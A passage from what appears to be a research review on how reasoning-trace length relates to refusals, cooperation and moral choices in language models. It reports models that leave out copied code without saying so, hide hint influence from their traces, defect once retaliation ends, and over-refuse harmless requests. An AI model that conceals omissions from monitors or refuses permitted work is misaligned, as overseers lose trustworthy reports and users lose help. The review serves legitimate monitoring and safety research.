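In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, another model that didn't reason before choosing, contributed in practically every round of a public goods game. Newer models are less generous, at least when told to maximize their own points. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with that instruction in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The eight newer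 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

Those models reasoned before choosing, but mostly at low effort, so they didn't need a long trace to defect. Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar, as a percentage, the other player's decision-making was to their own. A model could treat this percentage as the chance b that the other player will make the same choice, and assume that the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%.

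They gave Gemini this problem at four effort levels, the lowest of which allowed no written reasoning. At every level, it generally defected when similarity was low and cooperated when it was high. The switch was gradual at low effort but sharp at high effort, close to what the calculation gives. So in this game, more reasoning made Gemini follow the calculation more exactly, which favours cooperation when similarity is above 50%.

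*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found that newer models respond to what a game rewards. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents and adjusted mainly to the opponent's strategy and reputation. Some cooperated to the end, while others defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. In a control game where cooperating always paid best, they cooperated almost every time. Older models without reasoning had not done so reliably. De Melo and colleagues warn that the two generations also differ in scale, training data and safety training, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

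### Moral reasoning against a task of the same length

None of these games shows whether a model changed its choice because it reasoned about the decision or because it wrote more text before answering. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports an experiment that can distinguish between these explanations.

In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, but the state pays a bonus if it is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. Dana can report 38 minutes, enter 29, or ask for an extension. The model answers in two separate conversations. In one it judges which option is right for Dana, and in the other it takes Dana's place and chooses. OLMo-3-7B, an open-weight model, mostly chose an option it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios where it was under real temptation. With the incentive removed from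 those same scenarios, it did so in about one in ten.

Reblitz-Richardson then gave the model up to 512 tokens before it chose. In one condition, it had to reason about what was at stake. In the other, it had to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. Both conditions ended by forcing an answer in the same way.

Without the restatement condition, he would have had to compare 512 tokens of moral reasoning with an immediate answer, and any difference could have come from the extra text. With extra text, the model does more computation before answering, goes over the facts again, and has more text between the sentence about the bonus and its answer. Restating the situation does all of this too, so if only the amount of text mattered, restatement and moral reasoning should have had the same effect.

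He ran the test on OLMo-3 and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that acted against their own judgement. The percentage-point changes in the probability of the wrong option were:

| | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning, compared with restatement | −7.7 | −35.0 |
| Moral reasoning, compared with a truncated restatement | −11.2 | −32.0 |
| Truncated restatement, compared with a full one | +3.4 | −3.0 (not significant) |
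| 64 tokens of moral reasoning, compared with restatement | +2.4 (not significant) | −20.5 |

In both models, the wrong option was less likely after reasoning about the stakes than after the restatement. In Llama-3.1, its probability was only about 30% of what it was after the restatement, which implies a fall from roughly 50% to 15%. This is good evidence that the content of the reasoning matters beyond its length.

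Llama-3.1 finished its moral reasoning within the 512 tokens in 90% of runs, but OLMo-3 finished in only 8% and had to choose mid-argument in the rest. The truncated restatement tested whether being interrupted affects the choice. Cutting the restatement short made OLMo-3 slightly more likely to choose the wrong option, so the interruption itself seems to do some harm. The benefit of moral reasoning is therefore larger when the truncated restatement is the baseline, which is the fairer comparison. Reblitz-Richardson also let OLMo-3 reason for up to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios. Its decision matched the earlier forced one on 12 of them, and the other four changed in both directions. The OLMo-3 result therefore describes interrupted reasoning, and he does not compare the size of its effect with Llama-3.1's.

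A short reasoning trace that mentions the right consideration can have some of the effect of a long one. Llama-3.1 improved a great deal after 64 tokens of moral reasoning. In OLMo-3, adding to the restatement a single sentence that named the moral norm at stake had about a third of the effect of the full reasoning, although the estimate ranges from 18% to 64%.

The experiment also tests whether reasoning moves a model towards following rules or towards preventing harm. In most of the scenarios, the option that follows the rules is also the less harmful one. Reblitz-Richardson built 264 others in which obeying a written approval procedure lets an absent person come to harm, while breaking it openly would prevent the harm. Moral reasoning still made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the procedure. Gpt-oss-20b chose to break the procedure and protect the person in 54% of these scenarios without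 reasoning and in 25% after reasoning. Llama-3.1 changed much less and mostly moved towards contacting the person who could give approval, which would be too late to prevent the harm.

More reasoning thus made these models follow a stated rule more closely, which is safer only when the rule is a good one. If a refusal policy is too broad, a model that reasons about it at length might refuse harmless requests more often.

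### Higher effort in other tests of behaviour

Several researchers have varied reasoning effort in tests of harmful or biased decisions, but without a control of the same length. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), an instruction to pursue profit shifted the decisions of OpenAI's o4-mini by about 20 percentage points at low and default effort, but by only 3 at high effort. Models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level. The researchers call these results preliminary because they ran only ten trials per condition.

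*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested models on 285 moral choices at each of their effort settings and recorded how often they put protecting one party ahead of comparing the physical consequences. Several models did this less at higher effort, but no steady relationship held for all of them. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), higher effort helped gpt-oss-120b recognize harmful requests whose parts were scattered through a long text, though the model still gave some unsafe answers.

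These results are useful to someone choosing an effort setting. They don't show that reasoning length itself caused the effect, because the setting also changes how a model reasons.

### Penalizing length in training

Developers have a strong reason to shorten traces, because every token costs money. They can do this during reinforcement learning by giving a smaller reward to long answers. An experiment with Qwen3-4B used the reward

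$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The model tries each problem eight times, and z measures how long an answer is relative to the other right answers to that problem, in standard deviations. The function σ squeezes z into a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, a right answer of average length earns 0.80, one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length, so the penalty can't teach the model to give up early and guess.

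The training consisted entirely of mathematics problems, but it also changed how the model refused. The researchers tested it and two other small models with similar training on 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception. In all three, terse refusals without an explanation became more common, by roughly 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 8 and 3 points in the others, while refusals with an explanation became less common. The overall compliance rate changed only slightly, and not in the same direction in every model.

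The penalty mostly changed how the models refused and had little effect on whether they refused. An evaluator who counted only blunt refusals would conclude that shorter reasoning had made the models more cautious. Another language model classified the responses, and the three models tested were all small, so larger ones might respond differently.

The penalty also encouraged shortcuts. Qwen3-4B was asked to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one mistake. It was right 94% of the time before the training and 84% after it. Before the training, it checked the text word by word. In half of its wrong answers afterward, it had judged whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. In a programming task, it sometimes left out sections of code that it only had to copy, and nothing in its trace revealed this.

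Omissions in a trace can hide misbehaviour from people who monitor it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons traces may become harder to monitor. The evidence from Qwen3-4B is more mixed. The researchers added a hint, such as a professor's opinion, to multiple-choice questions and examined the traces where the model switched to the hinted answer. After training with a length penalty, the model was more likely to give the hint as a reason for switching. Earlier researchers had found that penalties made traces less open about hints, but they had searched for keywords, a method that also counts traces where the model mentions a hint and claims to ignore it.

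The length penalty changed what the model wrote as well as how much. The researchers tested whether the penalized model was more open about hints only because it wrote more short traces, since the original model might also have been more open in its short traces. They took the original model's rate of openness at each trace length and applied it to the penalized model's lengths. With the strongest penalty, this left about 59% of the increase in openness unexplained, which means that the two models differed in openness even when their traces were the same length.

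The same could be true of refusals. Sixty tokens of reasoning before a refusal may be a fair sign that the request was easy for the model. But if the developer then trains a new version with a penalty on reasoning length, 60 tokens from that version may only reflect the training.

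## When in the trace a refusal is settled

To find out when an outcome is settled, researchers have to test the trace at several points. They can cut it and generate new endings, or try to predict the refusal from the model's internal activity. Two groups have done this for refusals, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Ri and colleagues concluded that the trace is largely a rationalization of an outcome that was predictable from the start, while Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that it helps cause the outcome.

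### Cutting a trace and generating new endings

In prefix resampling, a researcher keeps the first part of a trace, generates many continuations from it, and counts how they end. Take the 900-token bicycle-lock trace, which led to an answer in general terms. Suppose a researcher cuts it at several points and runs the model 20 times from each, with these invented results:

| Text kept | Refusals in 20 runs |
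|---|---|
| Prompt only | 9 |
| First 60 tokens | 10 |
| First 300 tokens | 3 |
| First 600 tokens | 0 |

With only the prompt, the model is about as likely to refuse as to answer, and the first 60 tokens don't change that. Something between tokens 60 and 300 moves it towards answering, and by token 600 the refusals have stopped. Cutting the trace at more points would narrow down which sentence was responsible. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, though. If the true refusal rate at token 600 were 10%, 20 runs would still contain no refusals about 12% of the time.

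Letting the model write the rest of the trace tests whether the outcome is still open. Forcing an immediate answer at the cut, as in some of the experiments on trace length, takes less compute but tests only which answer the text so far makes most likely. The results can differ. After 60 tokens that mention only theft, every immediate answer might be a refusal, even if half of the full continuations would comply.

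### Predicting a refusal from the first token

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For example, with a list of only two numbers and weights of 2 and −1, (0.9, 0.2) gives a total of 1.6 and a refusal probability of 83%, while (0.1, 0.7) gives −0.5 and 38%. Researchers train the probe's weights on examples with known outcomes.

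Ri and colleagues trained probes on the first token of the trace in four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. On held-out prompts, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing gives 0.5. When used to classify each response as a refusal or a compliant answer, the probes were right 76% to 88% of the time, with the two classes weighted equally.

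The probes found little signal in most of the prompt, but the signal rose sharply at the end of the prompt. A classifier given only the first word of the trace scored between 0.50 and 0.60, so that word was almost uninformative.

This control rules out the opening word as the source of the signal, but not the wording of the request. The model has processed the whole prompt by the first token of the trace, and a person who saw only the prompt could often guess the outcome too. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene in a situation, and makes a stricter comparison by testing a probe against a classifier that reads the input text. In a model that reasoned first, the probe did little better than the text classifier before the reasoning began, but its AUROC reached 0.976 by the end of the reasoning. In a model that decided without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at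 the end of the prompt, while the text classifier scored 0.621. At least some decisions therefore form during a trace, although these were not refusals.

### What a good prediction leaves open

Even a very accurate prediction does not show that the model has already decided. Suppose that a model refuses half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and that a random choice of words near the end of the trace settles each outcome. A probe that only recognized which kind of prompt it had would score

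$$\text{AUROC} = 0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.90$$

The first term covers pairs in which the refusal came from a refusal-prone prompt and the compliant answer from the other kind of prompt. The second covers ties, which count as half. This probe would do about as well as the real ones, even though no outcome was settled until the end.

A probe could also be detecting that the model has recognized danger, which may not lead to a refusal. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of medical requests, translates models' internal activity into words. Safety concerns appeared while the model was still reading the request for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal appeared at that stage for only 5 of the 14, but for all 14 once the model was generating text. In six other cases, the same concerns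 appeared but the model complied. With so few cases the proportions are rough, but they suggest that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps.

Data from Ri and colleagues also suggest a gap between prediction and decision. They measured how far apart refusals and compliant answers were in the model's internal activity, relative to the spread within each group. The separation was large at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. If this separation measured how firmly the model had decided, the model would have wavered mid-trace, but their resampling results show no sign of that. More likely, the activity in the middle of a trace mostly reflects whatever the model is writing about at that point.

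### From the first fifth of the trace onwards

For their resampling experiment, Ri and colleagues generated eight traces per prompt, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If a share q of the eight answers are refusals, they define the variation at that cut as

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.44 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. If a coin toss decided every answer, the average would be 0.875. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and it fell further at later cuts.

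An average of 0.2 could mean that nearly half of the cuts had one dissenting answer, or that a fifth were evenly split and the rest unanimous. Either way, the partial trace usually favored one outcome strongly. But even when all eight answers agree at the 20% cut, the answers at the 100% cut could be different. The researchers also tracked overall error rates at each cut, and in most models compliance tended to rise with the share of the trace kept. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

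They then compared reasoning with no reasoning, using 32 answers per prompt in each condition. Reasoning changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful, so the outcome is not always fixed before the trace begins. These changes did not make any model better overall at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both kinds, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both.

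A test of safety measures in the same paper gives clearer evidence that the start of the trace matters. One measure, SafePath, begins every trace with "Let's think about safety first" and lets the model continue.

| | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
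| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

The five added words more than halved harmful compliance in Olmo-3 and more than doubled its over-refusals. Because they come after the prompt, these outcomes cannot all have been settled by the end of the prompt, however well a probe could predict them. The effect was much smaller in gpt-oss-20b.

### Changes of stance in the text

Many traces read as if the model were arguing with itself, but most of those studied by Ri and colleagues never switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. The 900-token bicycle-lock trace, for example, considers theft and then the possibility that the user owns the lock. To check whether such turns affect the outcome, Ri and colleagues took four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or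 neutral. Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of traces switched sides.

For each change, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. If 97 answers were refusals before the lock's possible owner came up and 95 were refusals afterwards, the new consideration would not have changed the outcome. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect. In about three quarters of them, at least 95% of the answers already agreed before the change.

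The changes that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. Qwen3-8B changed stance more often than gpt-oss-20b (an average of 1.20 times per trace, versus 0.32), but a smaller share of its changes affected the answer (about one in twelve, versus more than one in four). More visible back-and-forth in a trace therefore does not necessarily mean more changes that affect the answer.

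These percentages probably overstate how often a change of stance has no effect on the answers. When about half of the answers are refusals, comparing 100 answers from each side of a change can reliably detect only a shift of about 14 percentage points or more. The three labelling models also all agreed on only 64% of the segments in a check, so some of the changes may be labelling errors, which would have no effect on the answers. But neither problem explains why so many changes occurred when the answers were already nearly unanimous.

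*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores how harmful the traces and answers are and finds a similar lack of real reversals. Current models rarely explored harmful reasoning, and when they did, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

### Prompts on which the trace decides

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much of the variation in outcomes depends on which trace the model happens to write. To the five traces and 25 answers for each of their 1,946 prompts they added the same for 500 more borderline prompts, because some models refused too consistently. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The average standard deviations of these scores were:

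| | All answers to a prompt | Answers from the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The researchers take the fall from the first column to the second as evidence that the trace influences refusals, but the figure can fall even when the trace has no effect. Suppose a model gives five answers from each of five traces, and 24 of the 25 are refusals. The one compliant answer has nothing to do with its trace. The standard deviation of all 25 answers is 0.196. Four of the traces show no variation and the fifth has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the average within traces is 0.08, less than half the overall figure. The drops in the first three models are no larger than this, so they are weak evidence on their own. In gpt-oss-20b, the figure fell by a factor of about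 15, which is too large a drop to explain this way.

Individual prompts provide much stronger evidence. When the Llama model was asked to teach someone identity theft, two of its five traces always led to compliance and the other three always led to refusal. If the trace made no difference, the chance of the 25 answers splitting this way would be less than one in a million.

The model often announces its decision in the last sentence of a trace. One gpt-oss-20b trace about a drug laboratory ends with "Must refuse." Agreement among answers that follow a complete trace therefore shows that the model had decided by the end of the trace, but not where. To find where, Yamaguchi and colleagues used prefix resampling on 32 prompts for each of two models. On all of these prompts, the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace. They kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had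 the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each point.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1's traces, the variation dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, it declined gradually over the whole trace. The researchers then gave the Llama model different opening sentences and generated 15 continuations from each. They repeated this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had the same teacher. The average compliance scores included:

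| Request | Part of the opening sentence | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Identity theft | "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Insults for a classmate | "I need to come up with some comments to leave" | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Insults for a classmate | "the user is asking for help to come up with" | 0.00 | 0.00 |

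In these examples, the model refuses when it opens by describing someone else's request and complies when it opens by treating the task as its own. The pattern has exceptions, such as an opening about needing to figure out how to steal someone's personal information, which led to an average score of only 0.32.

In these cases, the model happened to pick one of several natural opening sentences, and the rest of the trace followed from that choice. The prompt had left the outcome open and no argument in the trace settled it, so it would be hard to call the outcome either a reflex or the result of deliberation. A reader could not tell any of this from the length of the trace.

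We don't know why the two models differ. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to copy traces may learn to write text that looks like deliberation without using it to decide, whereas gpt-oss-20b was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. But gpt-oss-20b is also more than twice as large, and with only one model of each kind, we can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

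### How the two studies fit together

The two studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest, because they describe different prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts. If 96 of 100 prompts each give the same outcome every time and the other 4 are evenly split, the average variation is only 0.04, even though the outcome is unsettled on those 4. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts like those 4 for their sentence-by-sentence test. Both groups studied gpt-oss-20b, whose average standard deviation of 0.045 suggests that its outcome hardly varied on most prompts. The model's outcome can therefore be predictable on average and still settle gradually on the prompts where its traces lead to different outcomes.

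The first fifth of a trace usually contains the opening sentence, so a model will show little variation at the 20% cut whether its opening sentence determines whether it refuses or it had already decided by the end of the prompt. To distinguish these cases, we need to compare different traces for the same prompt, as Yamaguchi's group did.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the trace is a rationalization. It can't be only a rationalization on prompts where different traces lead to different outcomes. On other prompts, the decision may settle early because the case is easy. Goodfire's probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions well from the start of the trace, but on graduate-level science questions they began near chance and improved as the model wrote. A blatantly harmful request probably resembles a recall question. A cleverly disguised one might too, if the model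 doesn't detect the disguise and treats the request as easy.

### Tokens written after the outcome is settled

If the outcome of a 1,000-token trace is settled by token 200, the other 800 tokens come after the decision. The outcome of a second trace might also be settled by token 200, but the trace might stop at token 400. The 600-token difference in length would then come entirely from tokens generated after the outcome was settled.

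The later part can dominate comparisons across many traces too. Suppose that the settling point varies with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and the amount written afterwards varies independently with a standard deviation of 400. The correlation between total length and the settling point is then

$$r = \frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 400^2}} = 0.24$$

so length accounts for only about 6% of the variation in when the outcomes settled. A penalty on length during training could remove hundreds of tokens from such traces without changing a single decision.

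Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured how much a model writes after settling on its answer, though not for refusals. They stopped Qwen3 models after every sentence and made them answer immediately. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics, writing search queries and choosing a software tool. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its final change. Stopping once the answer seemed stable saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%.

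These extra tokens may still be useful. A model may test its answer against an objection and keep it, even though the test could have changed it. Stopping early slightly lowers accuracy, which suggests that such checks catch a few mistakes. The settling point can also be identified only afterwards, because a reader of the first 200 tokens can't know whether the answer will change again. Immediate answers are noisy as well. On multiple-choice and mathematics questions, Datta and colleagues found about three switches per trace that soon reversed.

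### Measures that may do better than length

A token count treats every token alike, although some take a model much more work to produce than others. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting only the demanding ones. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can extract a provisional prediction after each layer. For routine words, this prediction comes close to the final one early on. A deep-thinking token is one whose prediction comes close only in about the last 15% of the layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in a trace that meet this test, so 180 such tokens in a 900-token trace give a ratio of 0.2.

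Across eight model variants tested on three mathematics competitions and a set of science questions, the deep-thinking ratio correlated with accuracy at 0.687 on average, whereas the token count correlated at −0.594. Both correlations come from averages over five groups of answers, which makes them look stronger than they are, and the groups mix easy and hard questions. A measure of the model's confidence did nearly as well as the deep-thinking ratio, at 0.605.

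Another of their tests is more convincing because it compares answers to the same problem. They sampled 48 answers per problem, kept half of them, and took a majority vote. With gpt-oss-120b on one competition, the vote was right 94.7% of the time when they kept the half with the highest deep-thinking ratios, 87.3% when they kept the shortest half, and 86.7% when they kept the longest half. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each answer.

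Chen and colleagues did not test refusals. Their method might help with traces that recite a policy, since stock phrases tend to settle in early layers and would add little to the count of deep-thinking tokens. But it measures only how deep in the layers each token settles, and tokens that justify a choice the model had already made could also settle late. The method also requires access to the model's layers, so customers of the large commercial providers can't use it.

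Probes are a more direct way to predict a refusal. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested them on models trained to reason on mathematics and science problems, with no further safety training. Accuracy rose steadily as the probe received more of the trace, and predictions became reliable after about half of it. This is slower than the first-token results suggest, perhaps because the models were trained differently.

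They also had seven computer science graduate students read harmful prompts and complete traces and predict whether the final answers would be safe. The students did worse than a probe trained on 100 examples. Students who had studied the same 100 examples did worse than those who had not, and interviews suggested that they had picked up misleading cues, including the length of the trace. The test had only 60 items, but it is a rare direct check of what happens when people judge a safety decision by length.

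### Length and candour

A long trace might seem more likely to disclose what influenced the model. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested this by giving 12 open-weight reasoning models questions with misleading hints and examining 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases | Median trace length |
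|---|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% | 4,832 tokens |
| Trace only | 55.4% | 4,276 tokens |
| Neither | 11.8% | 4,348 tokens |

In the remaining 0.5% of cases, the words appeared only in the final answer. The traces that never mentioned the hint were about as long as the others. The difference in length between the first two groups was statistically significant but tiny. If we drew one trace from each at random, one group's trace would be longer about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ in length. When Young compared the two groups within each model, the difference disappeared.

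Young's method should, if anything, have overstated how often models acknowledge the hint in long traces, because it searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", and a longer text is more likely to contain one by accident. About 6.5% of the outputs also hit a length limit, which makes the comparison among the longest traces less reliable. The study covers only cases where a model followed a hint. A model that omits a professor's opinion from its reasoning about anatomy might behave differently when it decides whether to refuse.

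When an influence is never mentioned in a trace, prefix resampling can still help locate it. *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples traces at different points to find out whether a hint acts early, through the way the model frames the question, or late, when the model weighs the evidence. The same test would work for an alarming word in a request that the model refuses without mentioning the word.

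## Confounds in comparing trace lengths, and a design that handles them

Suppose that a researcher gives a model 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 borderline ones. The model refuses 95 of the plainly harmful prompts, and every trace in that group has 150 tokens. It refuses 30 of the borderline prompts, and every trace in that group has 600 tokens. The average trace lengths are then

$$\text{refusals: } \frac{95 \times 150 + 30 \times 600}{125} = 258 \qquad \text{compliant answers: } \frac{5 \times 150 + 70 \times 600}{75} = 570$$

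Within each group, the reasoning traces for refusals and compliant answers are exactly the same length, even though these averages show the model reasoning more than twice as long before complying as before refusing. Guessing "refusal" for every short trace and "compliance" for every long one would be right 82.5% of the time, but guessing from the type of prompt would give the same 200 guesses.

The gap depends on which prompts the researcher included. The same problem arose when differences in discriminability made selfish choices look faster than generous ones. If the researcher adds 200 plainly harmless prompts and the model answers each after 150 tokens, the average for compliant answers falls to 265 and the gap almost disappears, even though the model hasn't changed.

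Sorting the prompts into two groups solves the problem here only because the prompts within each group are identical in every way that matters. Real prompts and traces differ in several other ways that can produce a gap in trace length.

### Prompt length and topic

A longer prompt gives a model more to restate, and some topics need more text whatever the model decides. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), traces were often long on competition mathematics and hard science questions and generally shorter on legal ones. A model might likewise write more about chemistry than about fraud. If it also refuses chemistry requests more often, its refusals will follow longer traces, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it struggles before refusing.

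One check is to compare the trace lengths of refusals and compliant answers on the same topic and at similar prompt lengths. If the gap shrinks, differences between the prompts were causing part of it. Another check is to add a paragraph of irrelevant background to some harmless prompts and measure how much longer the traces get.

### Traces that draft the answer

A model that is going to comply often works out its answer in the trace, whereas a refusal takes little working out. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, asked the reasoning model s1.1-32B what the "f word" is in Spanish, a question they classed as harmful. The model wrote a trace of more than 800 words and answered. In the passages the paper prints, the model tries out one Spanish swear word after another and never considers whether to answer.

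Someone who saw only the length of that trace might think the model had deliberated at length about whether to comply before doing so. To detect drafting, a researcher can mark where the trace starts working on the answer's content and count only the tokens before that point. A rougher check is whether longer traces go with longer final answers among the compliant runs. If they do, much of the length is probably drafting.

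### Stock refusals and recited policies

Safety training can directly determine the length of a refusal trace. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 refusals from one of two data sets. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, every trace is the sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the traces are long and vary with the request. One SafeChain trace, about a request for classified FBI information, has six paragraphs. The statement that the model can't help with this comes in the second paragraph, and the last four add reasons and plan the wording of the refusal.

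| | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B before safety training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

After training on DirectRefusal, the model answered the question about Spanish with the six-word trace it had learned and a refusal. Each of the two trained models may simply be imitating its training data, so comparing their refusals can't establish that one refuses by reflex and the other by deliberation. Nor does the comparison show that short traces make a model safer, because the two data sets differ in more than length. The DirectRefusal model may also have learned to refuse far too much, which the tests would not have revealed because they included no harmless requests that sound dangerous.

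The effect of safety data also depends on the model. Ri and colleagues tested a method called STAR-1, which trains models on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies. This training cut harmful compliance in Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised it in gpt-oss-20b from 26.5% to 71.7%.

Some models learn to recite rules instead of a stock sentence. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, which Yamaguchi and colleagues describe as having two stages. The model first learns from examples to recall and reason about safety policies, and then a judge model with access to the policies rewards it. In its trace about the drug laboratory, gpt-oss-20b calls the request disallowed twice before it quotes the policy on illicit behaviour, so the quotation lengthens the trace after the model has stated its verdict.

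Near-identical wording across refusals and a length that barely changes with difficulty are both signs of a template, although constant length doesn't mean that every case is equally easy for the model. *m2sv* (2026), which tests models on matching maps to street photographs, reports that fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model wrote traces of nearly constant length at every level of difficulty, even though fine-tuning had made them more accurate. The best check is to run the same prompts on a version of the model from before safety training, if the developer has released one.

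### Tokenizers and models

Different models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the same input can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens in Claude Opus 4.7 as before. He also quotes an increase of about 30% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. If this also applies to traces, the text of a 600-token trace from Sonnet 4.6 would count as about 780 tokens in Sonnet 5, and a researcher might mistakenly conclude that the newer model deliberates more.

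Researchers comparing open-weight models with different tokenizers can count words or characters, or run every trace through the same tokenizer. Customers of commercial models can't do this when the traces are hidden, but they can run a reference text through both tokenizers and adjust the token counts for the difference.

Models also differ in how much they usually write. *U-Space* (2026) combined traces from three models on general-knowledge questions and found a second peak in the distribution of lengths, caused by this difference between models. Plotting each model separately prevents readers from mistaking the two peaks for fast and slow thinking.

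### Token caps and discarded runs

Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and many discard the runs that reach the limit. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, on 1,319 school mathematics problems with a cap of 512 tokens, a model was right 99.0% of the time when it finished and 31.8% of the time when it didn't. The interruption itself causes part of that difference, but anyone who kept only the finished runs would conclude that the model almost never makes mistakes. Discarding people who missed a deadline similarly distorted the cooperation experiments.

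Raising the token cap still leaves many traces unfinished. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tested a distilled model on 50 harder mathematics problems and found that 58% of traces were unfinished with a cap of 600 tokens and 22% with a cap of 4,096. With the higher cap, 22 traces finished in under 750 tokens and 11 ran past 4,000, so the full length of the longest traces is unknown. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), successive increases in the cap reduced unfinished runs from 80% to 50% to 31%. The paper interprets this as a sign that unfinished runs depend at least as much on the difficulty of the problem as on the cap.

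Automatic scoring can hide the fact that responses were cut off. The same paper used a language model as a judge and found that 63.3% of its 2,000 responses had hit the cap, although a program had extracted a verdict from them without error. A program that labels refusals could likewise label unfinished responses. The remedy is to record why each run stopped. OpenAI marks capped responses as incomplete and warns that a model can reach the limit before it has written any visible answer. It recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first.

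A trace can also be unfinished because the model stopped too soon. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies models that no longer write complete traces after further training. In one experiment, 41.8% of responses were unfinished, nearly all because they had reached the limit. In another, 55.1% were unfinished, but only 0.4% had reached the limit. Raising the limit could help only in the first experiment.

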